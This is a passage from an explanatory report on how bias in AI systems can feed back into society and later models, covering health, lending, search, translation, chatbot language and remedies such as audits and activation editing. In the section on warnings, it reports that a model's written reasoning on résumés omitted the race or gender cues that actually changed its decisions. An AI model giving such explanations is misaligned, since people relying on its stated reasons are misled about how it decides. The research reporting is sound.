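Health records have a similar weakness, because they show what treatment people received and only indirectly how ill they were. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as more attention from nurses. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs and used them as a measure of need. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, largely because they had less access to care. They therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score required for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Ranking patients by illness instead would have raised Black patients' share of those automatically selected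 from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Checking the software against later bills would have revealed little wrong, because it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The error was in choosing costs as the thing to predict, a problem researchers call label bias. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer on a version that also predicted health, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

This could become a loop. Two women might be equally ill, but one lives near a clinic and has $10,000 of treatment in a year, while the other can't get time off work and has $6,000. If the programme takes patients with predicted costs above $8,000, only the first woman gets a nurse, who books her more appointments. A year later her bills are higher still, the second woman's are again about $6,000, and the software's predictions seem to have been right for both. In Pagan and colleagues' classification,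 this is a feature loop while only the records change, and also an individual loop if the second woman gets sicker for lack of care.

Obermeyer and colleagues measured the bias in the scores but did not follow patients through repeated rounds, so the second half of this account is an inference. The opposite could also happen. These programmes aim to prevent emergencies, so a good one should lower the bills of the patients it takes. The woman it left out might end up in hospital with a $40,000 bill, which would raise her score and correct the record, but only after she had come to serious harm.

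The finding about the scores also comes from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes. But the mistake of using bills to estimate need is probably common, because bills are easy to obtain and need is hard to measure.

More data does not necessarily help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that adding information can make a model better at predicting the record but worse at predicting what the record is meant to measure. Suppose a man's address has little to do with whether he commits crimes but, because police patrol some areas more heavily, a lot to do with whether he is arrested. A model that uses his address will predict arrests better and crime worse. Its developers will probably keep the address, because they can check the model only against arrests.

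### Stereotypes that come true

Records that seem to confirm a decision can also be accurate, unlike the wrong or incomplete ones described so far. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) describes how this can happen, using a model that involves no software. Employers have beliefs about how many members of each group have trained for a skilled job, and workers decide whether training is worth it. If employers expect few members of a group to have trained, its members gain less from training, so fewer of them train and the employers turn out to be correct. This can happen even if the two groups are identical to begin with.

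In a simple version with invented numbers, the skilled job pays $10,000 more than the alternative. In both groups, people's training costs are spread evenly between nothing and $10,000. Employers can't see who has trained, so they give a test. Half of trained applicants clearly pass, 80% of untrained applicants clearly fail, and the rest get a doubtful result. An employer loses three times as much on an untrained employee as it gains on a trained one, so it hires applicants with doubtful results only if it expects more than 75% of them to be trained.

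| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share that employers expect to have trained | 80% | 50% |
| Share of doubtful cases who would then be trained | 91% | 71% |
| Do employers hire doubtful cases? | Yes | No |
| Chance of the job with training | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of the job without training | 20% | 0% |
| Value of training to the worker | $8,000 | $5,000 |
| Share who train | 80% | 50% |

The first and last rows match, so neither employers nor workers have a reason to change. A hiring model built from these records would correctly learn that members of group B are less likely to be qualified. If recruiters then followed the model's recommendations, training would remain less worthwhile for the next young people in group B. Better measurement can't fix this, because the records contain no error.

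Pagan and colleagues would call this an individual loop, and an "adversarial" one, because people respond deliberately to the decision rule. The word fits an applicant who games a credit score, but it is an odd description of a school-leaver who decides against a course because she sees it won't get her a job.

Coate and Loury found that affirmative action may or may not break the loop. In the example, firms hire 84% of group A and 25% of group B. Suppose the law requires equal rates, and group B is small enough that firms comply by hiring more of its members instead of fewer from group A. They must take everyone in group B with a doubtful result and 60% of those who clearly failed. An untrained member of group B then has a 68% chance of being hired, so training is worth only $3,200, and the share who train falls from 50% to 32%. Firms have to lower their standard again to keep the rates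 equal, and the share who train eventually settles at 20%. The law has equalised hiring but made the stereotype more accurate, an outcome Coate and Loury call a patronising equilibrium.

The same law could also work. If 80% of group B trained, firms could comply while holding everyone to the same standard, and the stereotype would disappear. In this example, something else, such as free courses, would first have to raise group B's training rate to that level, but with other numbers the law could do more to raise it. The model also leaves out things that could help, such as the example set by the first people from a group to get skilled jobs. It shows that a policy's effect on behaviour can undo its effect on hiring, but gives little indication of how often that happens.

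### A fairness rule that lowers credit scores

The same difficulty arises for fairness rules built into software. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens to a disadvantaged group's credit scores after a bank adopts such a rule. In the paper's main simulation, a borrower's score rises by 75 points if she repays a loan and falls by 150 if she defaults, and each default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan. If her chance of repaying is between about 67% and 80%, a loan would therefore raise her score on average but lose the bank money.

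| Borrowers' chance of repaying | Bank's result on 100 loans, in units of the profit from one repaid loan | Average change in borrowers' scores |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | +25 | +41 |
| 75% | −25 | +19 |
| 60% | −100 | −15 |

The bank breaks even on borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying, while borrowers' scores rise on average if that chance is above 67%. A bank that cares only about profit therefore never lowers a group's average score in this model, but it refuses people between 67% and 80% whose scores would probably have risen. A fairness rule helps if it makes the bank lend to these people, but does harm if it pushes lending well below 67%.

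Liu and colleagues tested two lending rules on a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, using the figures for Black and White borrowers. The first rule required a bank to lend to the same share of each group. Under this rule, the bank lent to so many Black applicants with a low chance of repaying that the average Black score fell. The second required the bank to lend to the same share of those in each group who would repay, and it did not lower the average. When the researchers raised the bank's loss on a default to ten times its profit on a repaid loan, neither rule lowered the average, because the bank lent so cautiously that even under the first rule it made few enough loans for Black borrowers to gain on average.

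Liu and colleagues prove that either rule can help in cases where the other harms. They also discuss an alternative in which the bank chooses its loans to raise the group's average score as much as possible while giving up only a set amount of profit. This requires a good estimate of how loans affect scores. Another model they cite, by Lily Hu and Yiling Chen, is more hopeful about the labour market. In it, requiring equal hiring in temporary jobs leads to lasting equality in permanent ones.

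The simulation covers a single round of lending and measures the outcome only by credit scores. A woman who uses a loan to repair her van and keep working may be better off even if she later misses payments. The model also assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged on average, so it leaves out any harm from being unable to borrow. Over longer periods, wider changes could outweigh the rule's effect. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of this research, gives the example of economic trends that alter who applies for loans.

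The result also depends on whether the bank's estimates are right. Liu and colleagues show that if a bank underestimates how reliably a group repays, fairness rules are less likely to do harm, because some of the extra loans go to people who were likely to repay. The bank in the opening example had made this mistake about one group. It could not tell from its records whether equal lending would help or hurt that group, because it had never lent to anyone in it.

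## Has the whole cycle been observed outside the laboratory?

Nobody appears to have followed a social bias through the whole cycle outside the laboratory. Researchers would have to measure the bias in a society independently of the AI system, then show that the system carries it, that the system changes people or institutions, and that this change makes a later system worse. The bias would also have to be the same at every step. Glickman and Sharot's experiment with sad faces went from people to a network and back, but it involved no social group and no second network. The studies of policing records either simulated the loop or could not have detected it.

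*Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) explains why field evidence is scarce even for systems that recommend videos, purchases or routes. The available data usually show what users chose but not what the system had suggested, and outsiders don't know how often a platform retrains its system. A full study would need to record the suggestions, people's reactions and the retraining in every round. Most of this information belongs to large companies, which rarely publish it.

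### Image searches in unequal countries

In one of the closest attempts, *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022) began by comparing countries' scores on the World Economic Forum's index of gender inequality, which covers work, education, health and politics, with their Google image results for the word "person". Research assistants searched in each country's main language, through a connection that made their computer appear to be in that country, and counted the men and women in the first 100 pictures. Men's share tended to be higher in more unequal countries, both in August 2021 (37 countries, a correlation of 0.47) and that November (52 countries, 0.50). Men made up about 90% of the results in Hungary and Turkey, and about half in Iceland and Finland.

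A correlation of 0.5 means that inequality accounts for about a quarter of the variation between countries. Belgium's results had the highest share of women, about 70%, although Iceland tops the index for equality. The comparison can't show that inequality caused the skew. Unequal countries may differ from more equal ones in wealth or in how many local web pages Google can choose from, and countries that share a language share many of the same pages.

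To find out whether such results affect people, Vlasceanu and Amodio showed 130 Americans mock-ups of Google results for four jobs that few of them would know: chandler, draper, peruker (a wig-maker) and lapidary (a gem-cutter). Some pages showed nine men for every woman, as in Hungary, and others showed an even split, as in Iceland. Beforehand, participants mostly assumed that these workers were men. Afterwards, they named a woman as the more likely worker in 58% of answers if they had seen an even split, compared with 31% if they had seen mostly men. Participants then looked at photographs of a male and a female applicant and chose between them. They picked the woman about 24 percentage points more often if they had seen the evenly split pages.

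The pages full of men did not measurably strengthen the original assumption (p = 0.32), while the even pages removed it. That looks more like entrenchment than amplification, since people kept a belief that different pictures would have changed. In a follow-up with 137 people, however, the male-heavy pages did strengthen the assumption, though pages with 70% women moved people about three times as far in the other direction. In a last experiment with 128 people, those who had seen mostly women were about 33 points more likely to hire a woman than those who had seen mostly men.

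Using unfamiliar jobs helps isolate the effect of the pictures, but it probably also enlarges that effect, because participants had little else to go on. The hiring decisions were hypothetical, and participants answered straight after seeing the pages. The study also combines different populations, since the most skewed results came from countries like Turkey and the changes in belief were measured in Americans.

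Vlasceanu and Amodio write that their findings suggest a cycle, but they did not test its last step. They did not examine a later search system to see whether such hiring choices had made its results more skewed.

### Wikipedias in small languages

The last step of the cycle may be easier to see in languages with little text online, where a few thousand bad articles can make up a large part of the text a model has for learning the language. The harm is a form of erasure. Translation software, for example, has been trained on little Greenlandic text, so it writes Greenlandic badly. People who don't speak the language use the software to add articles to the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Developers then collect Wikipedia as training text, so later translation software is trained on the earlier software's mistakes.

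Greenlandic was neglected before the software existed. Eurac Research's *Greenland* reports that people still need Danish to get ahead, and that public authorities often write legal documents in it. In September 2025 the committee responsible for Wikipedia's language editions decided to close the Greenlandic one. Its statement, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, reports that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed over two decades, although roughly 60,000 people speak the language. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Machine translators had "frequently produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language", and the only active administrator had to find and delete it.

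Speakers of other languages have similar complaints. That month, the journalist Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* that volunteers on four African-language editions thought 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. A Nigerian speaker of Fulfulde told him that Google Translate translated the word for January as June, while ChatGPT translated it as August or September. These reports show that the articles and the translation tools are both bad, but not that one made the other worse.

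Machine-translated text gets into training data. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a multilingual counterpart of C4. Of its 143,708 supposedly Yiddish pages, at least 29.8% appeared to be machine translations and 21.9% were in Hebrew. Only 42.2% came from known Yiddish sources. Katz and colleagues then trained an existing model further on a cleaner collection. It wrote more natural Yiddish than general-purpose models, whose Yiddish was often too close to German. But the new collection has about 915 million words, roughly three times as many as mC4's Yiddish pages, so some of the improvement may come from the extra text.

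Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, come closer to testing the damage. They removed text in the wrong script and duplicate or near-duplicate articles from every edition except the English one. This cut 29% of articles and 12% of the text. They then trained small models on the raw and filtered versions of 50 editions and had them sort texts by topic. Most scores differed by less than five points. Filtering raised the score by 12 points for Cebuano, a Philippine language whose edition has 6.1 million articles, about 99% of them by bots. It lowered the score by 12 points for Acehnese, spoken in Indonesia, apparently because that edition had only 13,000 articles to begin with.

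So bad text can make a model perform worse, but for a very small language it may still be better than almost no text. When Tatariya and colleagues adapted a larger existing model to Acehnese, it did better with the filtered text. But the filters mostly caught pages that bots had made from templates, and the researchers say machine translation is hard to detect without human readers. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about translated articles.

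A much larger study gives a more favourable picture of translation software. In January 2019 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, added Google Translate to a tool that gives editors a draft translation to correct. *The AI Democratization Paradox* (Zhu and Walker, 2026) compared 78 language editions that got Google Translate at once and 12 that got it by August 2020 with 42 whose languages Google did not support. The study estimates that the change added 71 translated articles a month to the average edition. In the last six months studied, the gain equalled 139% of the earlier output. Editors deleted a smaller share of translations than before, and they translated women's biographies at twice the rate expected from the existing stock of articles.

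This is good evidence that the software changed what people published, and it counts against the idea that more machine translation always means worse articles. It is weaker evidence about languages in Greenlandic's position. Zhu and Walker's quality score is based on features such as references, sections and length, so a well-organised article in meaningless Greenlandic could score well. A low deletion rate is reassuring only if somebody who can read the articles is checking them. Zhu and Walker also left out editions with fewer than 20 translations and those with sudden spikes that suggested bots or coordinated campaigns, which may be where the worst articles are. Even active communities have had trouble. According to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*, editors restricted a number of paid contributors after their AI translations swapped sources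 or added unsourced sentences.

For small languages, there is evidence of the original neglect, the poor machine translations, the articles people made from them and, for Yiddish, the presence of such text in training data. The claim that this text has made any later translation system worse is still an inference. Native speakers could test it by comparing the output of systems trained with and without the machine-translated pages.

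### Chatbot words in human speech

Words are easier to trace than beliefs. Early versions of ChatGPT used a few words, such as "delve" and "meticulous", unusually often, so researchers can look for them in what people say and write. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 talks from machine-learning conferences and found that words typical of chatbots had become more common in both abstracts and talks. But an author can paste a chatbot's sentence into an abstract and then read it out on stage, so the increase doesn't show that anyone's own vocabulary has changed.

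Unscripted speech is a better test. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, since extended to April 2026) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes screened for spontaneous conversation. The researchers estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by combining other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their estimates, but the rise was statistically credible for only 13.

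*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) is more cautious. It also found a moderate overall rise in the use of these words in unscripted speech, but no significant rise for "delve", and it notes that many of the words were already becoming more common before 2022. Chatbots may have picked up an existing trend and accelerated it. Yakura and colleagues checked for this by treating each of 28 earlier dates as ChatGPT's release date, and found no comparable acceleration.

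They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each object, the chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. Like the experiments with tissue samples, this one ended too soon to show whether the effect lasts.

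Together these studies make it likely that habits pass from models to people on a large scale. This matters for Taori and Hashimoto's calculation, which assumed that people go on producing the same data as before. But prejudice may spread less easily than vocabulary, because people can start saying "delve" without changing their beliefs, while they may have good reasons to reject a claim that women are bad at mathematics.

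A loop can also reverse, as happened with "delve". By the last six months of the data, its use had fallen to 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in a general sample. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people avoided the word once it became known as a sign of AI. OpenAI's later models also used it much less. A stereotype might not fade in the same way, because a habit of picturing engineers as men is harder to notice than a conspicuous word.

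### Falling prejudice while algorithms spread

Prejudice has fallen on several long-running measures as AI systems have spread, whereas it would be expected to grow if those systems were driving a strong vicious cycle everywhere. The psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji analysed more than 7.1 million tests that Americans took on the Project Implicit website between 2007 and 2020, when search engines and social media feeds became part of daily life. Bias in people's stated attitudes fell for every group studied, from 22% for age to 98% for race. Bias on implicit association tests fell by 65% for sexual orientation and 26% for race, but it hardly changed for age, disability or body weight.

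Visitors to such a website choose to take the test, so they are not a representative sample of Americans, and the data end before ChatGPT was released. The persistence of age bias is consistent with the cycle that Chu and colleagues describe, but it is equally consistent with any other explanation of lasting ageism.

Opinion polls go back further, and Alice Eagly and colleagues combined American ones from 1946 to 2018. They found that the share of people who considered men and women equally intelligent rose from 35% to 86%. Over the same period, the belief that women are the more affectionate and compassionate sex grew stronger, so stereotypes about one group can move in different directions. Worldwide, the United Nations Development Programme reported in 2023 that almost nine in ten people held at least one bias against women, such as thinking that men make better political leaders, and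 that this share had barely changed in a decade.

Studies of old books and newspapers also show a decline. Nikhil Garg and colleagues found that associations between gender and occupations in American English weakened over the twentieth century, particularly after the 1960s. Most of their data end around 2000, before algorithms could have had much influence. Adding recent web text would not solve this, because AI models now write a large share of new pages and developers train them to avoid open insults. The extended data might therefore show falling prejudice even if people's attitudes had stayed the same.

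Some trends have recently reversed. Support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's polls rose from 27% of Americans in 1996 to 71% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 68% in 2025. The rise coincided with the spread of recommendation systems and the slight fall with the spread of chatbots, but this is poor evidence that either technology caused the change. Laws, political campaigns and the replacement of older generations by younger ones also affect these figures.

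Prejudice can decline despite a harmful loop, because the loop may slow the decline without stopping it, as in the toy model. It can also rise when the system is harmless, if something else is making people more prejudiced. The long-run figures are evidence against the most alarming version of the cycle, in which bias grows without limit and overwhelms everything else. To conclude more than that, researchers need to know what would have happened without the system.

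### A study that could settle it

Introducing a system in stages would provide that comparison. Suppose a national employment service plans to give its 200 offices a tool that ranks job applicants, and draws lots to decide which offices get it first. Before anyone uses it, researchers record who gets interviews and have staff rate some made-up applications by themselves. They repeat both measurements every six months and keep a log of what the tool recommended. With invented figures, the results for one group might look like this:

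| Share of applicants over 55 who get an interview | Before | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices with the tool | 20% | 21% | +1 point |
| Offices still waiting for it | 20% | 25% | +5 points |

Results for older applicants improved in both sets of offices, so a national survey would show progress. But they improved by four points less in the offices with the tool, and that difference is the tool's effect. Staff rate the made-up applications without the tool, so those ratings would show whether they had also picked up its bias.

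To test the last step, the developer trains two copies of the next version while some offices are still waiting for the tool, one on records from offices that have used it and one on the same number of records from offices that haven't. If the first copy ranks the same older applicants lower than the second does, the tool has made its successor worse, and the researchers have observed the whole cycle for one bias. If the two copies rank those applicants the same, the loop is weak or absent in this case.

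The two sets of offices in such a study might not stay separate. Staff who move between offices would take their habits with them, and the developer might update the tool during the trial with records from every office. Two years may also be too short to detect slow changes, such as older people giving up on applying.

General chatbots are harder to study because almost every group of people has been exposed to them. Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks in April 2023, far too short a time to change people's views of women or older people. Researchers could learn more when a company launches a new product in some countries a year or more before others, as happened when Google Translate reached some Wikipedias before others. They would have to start surveys in both sets of countries before the launch.

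## What can break the cycle, and at what cost?

Weakening one link can weaken the whole cycle, because the strengths of the links multiply. In the toy model, society's bias settled at 30 units when the loop returned 0.9 of it each round. Halving the strength of any one link, whether by making the model less biased or by making people less ready to follow it, lowers the returning share to 0.45, and the bias then settles at about 5.5 units. This calculation assumes that bias returns by a single route. If biased output also reaches the next model through the web, warning readers about it does not close that route.

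### Repairing the model

Keeping human text in the training data slows the loss of rare content but preserves old prejudices, so developers may also want to change how often each group appears in the data. If 67 of 100 photographs of cooks show women, a developer can discard 34 of those or add 34 of men. *GLEaN* (Ding, Bent and Wendell, 2026) cites work by Vongani Maluleke and colleagues in which balanced training data corrected the demographic skew of image generators. But when Tianlu Wang and colleagues (2019) balanced photographs for recognition systems so that each label appeared equally often with men and women, the models still amplified the link between labels and gender about as much as before. The photographs probably contained other, unlabelled clues to gender. Discarding photographs also removes about a third of the collection in the cook example, and far more when one group is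 rare.

Telling a finished model not to discriminate takes almost no effort, and it works in simple tests. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four instructions, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a long statement of fair hiring principles. With plain résumés and a plain request, the gaps between groups nearly vanished. But when the researchers added text from Meta's careers page to the prompt, three leading commercial models favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates. The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers cut the page's praise of diversity, which might have explained their direction. Having the models reason before they answered removed the gaps, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back.

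In other hiring tests, too, rewording the prompt was an unreliable fix. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), neither of two instructions against bias worked consistently better than no instruction. Asking for reasons was meant to change only the gap between men and women, but it made the models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports that asking 18 models for a rationale helped some and made others worse.

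An instruction can also shrink the average gap between groups while making individual decisions less sound. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models 65 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision had eight versions, one for a man and one for a woman of each of four races, plus a "blind" version that mentioned neither race nor gender. The table shows the average distance between a model's answer and its own blind answer, measured in log-odds. A difference of 1 multiplies the odds of a yes by about 2.7.

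| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

A large distance does not necessarily change an answer if the model was already nearly certain. But every instruction moved both models further from the decision they would have made without the information. In several cases, the models became more likely to answer yes for everyone. For one scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 went from favouring men to disfavouring them when told to imagine not knowing the applicant's gender.

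Neither people nor models can forget an applicant's race on request, but a model can query a copy of itself that was not told it. Christian and Mazor let models send such a copy a question with details like race removed, so that its answer could not depend on them. The weak point is that the models must remove these details themselves. Even when told to ignore race and gender or to imagine not knowing them, GPT-4.1 queried the copy in only 24% to 35% of cases. Qwen did so less often and usually left words like "he" or "her" in the question.

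Ordinary software can clean résumés more reliably. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a filter caught every Japanese name in the test résumés. But hobbies and languages can reveal the same information as a name, and the dialect experiments showed that a person's way of writing can too. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured applicants who listed an alumni group of Howard University or Morehouse College, two historically Black institutions, over those who listed Georgetown or Emory.

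### Editing what the model represents

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the model's internal calculations. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. The researchers averaged these points for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, and took the line between the two averages as the model's "race direction". They did the same for gender. Then, while the model read a résumé, they moved every point to the middle of that line and left its position in all other directions alone. In symbols,

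v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v is the original point, u is the direction (with length 1), v·u is how far along it the point lies, and b is the midpoint. If the average is 3 for Black applicants and −1 for White ones, b is 1, and every résumé ends up at 1 whatever its starting position.

In four open models, this method cut the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in all of them, even with the realistic details that had made the instructions fail. It also worked when the college was the only clue to race. The directions came from invented scenarios and the test used real résumés, so the results were not just due to fitting the method to the test data. The method also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by between 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 points for one version of Gemma 3.

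An employer who rents a commercial chatbot can't make this edit, because only the developer has access to the model's internals. Karvonen and Marks tested only two races and two genders. Age might be harder to neutralise, because it is a continuous scale and almost every date on a résumé is a clue to it. The edit is meant to neutralise race and gender in decisions, so a model could treat Maria's job application fairly and still write stories in which she fails Spanish.

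### Warning the people who use it

People tend to follow a system's advice, so an employer could warn them about its errors. In the experiments with tissue samples, telling people how often the advice was wrong more than halved the errors they made while using it. But somebody has to measure how often a system is wrong before an employer can give such an accurate and specific warning.

A system's explanations of its own decisions are a poor substitute. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when they altered only the applicant's apparent race or gender. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, and instead made sensible remarks about skills and experience.

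Ding and colleagues tried to show a model's bias to people with no statistical training. They had Stable Diffusion XL generate many portraits for each of 40 descriptions, such as "a doctor" and "a felon". For each description, they lined up the faces and took the median colour at every point to get one typical face. Software classified only six of the 40 faces as women. The faces for criminals and marginalised people were darker than those for professionals.

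The researchers showed 291 Americans either these portraits or a table with the same information. The figures below are the average agreement for both groups combined, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust what AI produces | 3.64 | 3.13 |
| AI treats groups equally | 3.39 | 2.64 |
| AI has a positive impact | 3.48 | 3.30 |
| Developers build AI responsibly | 3.25 | 3.14 |

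The last change was not statistically significant. The portraits and the table worked about equally well, though people spent 56 seconds on the portraits and 83 on the table. Republicans who saw the portraits were more concerned about the patterns, which Ding and colleagues consider promising. But this difference was one of only two significant results among 114 such comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one.

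The study measured people's beliefs about AI straight after they had seen evidence of its bias. It did not measure prejudice, or whether anybody would resist a biased recommendation the next day. Ding and colleagues warn that, without an explanation, the portraits might even reaffirm the stereotypes they are meant to expose. The experiment with financial managers gives some reason to worry, because its participants knew that an AI had made the pictures and still chose White men more often afterwards. A follow-up to GLEaN could test for this by asking people to pick the most likely felon from a set of faces before and after they see the portraits.

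Someone who discounts all AI advice loses the benefit of accurate advice. People became more accurate by working with a program that was always right.

### Audits, appeals and participation

Institutions can act on biased systems even when individual users don't notice the bias. An audit gives a company a reason to fix its product, and naming the company seems to help. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three companies' software for classifying gender from photographs. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later, all three companies had released new versions, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the original audit, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. The three companies may partly have tuned their software to a test they knew, but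 the difference between them and the other two is hard to explain without the audit.

A legal duty to audit has achieved less. Since July 2023 New York City has required employers to have certain automated hiring tools independently audited every year and to publish the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. The other 373 may not have been breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tool. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases. The audits must cover race and sex but not age, and employers may keep using a tool that does badly in its audit.

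Audits are also limited by gaps in the records, such as the missing repayment histories of people a bank wrongly refused. One remedy is to collect the missing evidence deliberately. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank one unit, a default costs it four, and it lends to 100 people from a group it normally refuses. If 70% of them repay, the bank loses 50 units and has confirmed its policy. If 90% repay, it gains 50 units and has discovered a mistake it would otherwise have repeated for years. The experiment also harms the borrowers who default. The patrol correction likewise requires sending some officers to every district.

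Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman tested this idea on past applications to a large company. Their algorithm gave extra credit to applicants whose prospects were uncertain, often because the firm had seen few people like them. The applicants it selected were more likely to be hired if interviewed than those the firm's recruiters selected, and more of them were Black or Hispanic. A conventional algorithm also selected applicants who were more likely to be hired than the recruiters' picks, but far fewer of them were Black or Hispanic.

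An appeal can correct a single decision, and also the record if the developer keeps the result. But few people appeal. In 2023, the private insurers that run part of Medicare, which mostly covers Americans over 65, denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment. According to KFF, a health policy organisation, patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those. Many of the decisions will have involved no AI. People presumably appeal the worst denials, so the rest were probably sounder, but many mistakes must still have stood.

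AI adds a further obstacle. People often can't tell why a system decided as it did, so they have trouble knowing whether it discriminated against them, as Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*. Appeals can also skew the data. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 100 people in each of two groups, and 40 from the more confident group appeal and win, but only 10 from the other do. The next model will learn from four times as many corrections about the first group.

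Participation involves affected people earlier. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food to other organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each helped build a model of how they would choose who got a donation, and the system ranked recipients by a vote among these models. The researchers report a fairer distribution, and the exercise exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's staff had been deciding. The approach suits a small organisation whose participants broadly share a goal, which a bank and the people it refuses may not. Participation also takes time and can distress those who take part, as it did the Korean red-teamers.

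### Can algorithms reduce discrimination?

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, makes the hopeful argument that discrimination can be easier to detect in an algorithm than in a person. A manager who rejects a woman may not know his own reasons, and no court can rerun his decision with a man's name on the form. An algorithm's developers have to specify what it predicts and which records it learns from. An investigator with access to the system can change one detail and see whether the result changes. Christian and Mazor similarly report that they could measure a language model's bias in a single decision, which they consider impossible with people.

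Kleinberg and another group of colleagues offered evidence the same year from bail decisions in New York City. They estimated that an algorithm could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer defendants with no rise in the outcome it predicted, mainly failure to appear in court, and could also have reduced racial disparities. The researchers could not see how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so they used the fact that some judges release more people than others. The study did not change any real decisions, and a judge may have good reasons that the data do not contain.

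The argument depends heavily on whether outsiders have access to the system and its data. An applicant rejected by a company's secret system knows no more about why than one rejected by a manager. The health-cost software was fixed because outsiders had the data and the manufacturer cooperated.

### Does repairing bias leave its causes alone?

In *Algorithmic harms and digital ageism in the use of surveillance technologies*, Clara Berridge and Alisa Grigorovich argue that a fairer system may still be the wrong answer. In nursing homes in the United States and Canada, the COVID-19 pandemic exposed poor staffing and infection control. Public demand for structural change soon faded, they argue, but the push for sensors, tracking and fall detectors did not. Even a fall detector trained on every kind of older body would leave a home with too few staff. It would also put residents under closer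 watch, along with the care workers, many of whom are badly paid immigrant women.

Berridge and Grigorovich worry that calls for inclusion assume older people want to be in the data. They also draw on disability scholars who argue that more data can't always help. Systems that find patterns tend to treat unusual cases as noise, and disabled people differ so much from one another that many will remain unusual in any dataset.

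In *Algorithmic Reparation* (2021), Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang argue that most work on fair algorithms assumes that society rewards merit, then tries to neutralise the differences between groups. In an unequal society, neutral treatment preserves the effects of past injustice. A screening tool might ignore race and still reward unpaid internships that only wealthier students can afford. Davis and colleagues want algorithms designed to identify and undo such harms.

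This is a strong argument against stopping once a model is repaired, but a weaker one against repairing it at all, because a patient who doesn't get a nurse because of a bad score needs the score fixed whatever else is wrong with the health system. Reparation also requires somebody to decide which groups are owed what, and in Coate and Loury's model, preferential treatment can make a stereotype more accurate.

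### Whose picture of society?

A third group of critics thinks developers already do too much. They argue that when a company adjusts its model so that half the chief executives it depicts are women, it replaces the world as it is with one its staff prefer, and users may not know. A handful of companies can do this for hundreds of millions of people who never agreed to it. Gemini's pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War were an embarrassing example.

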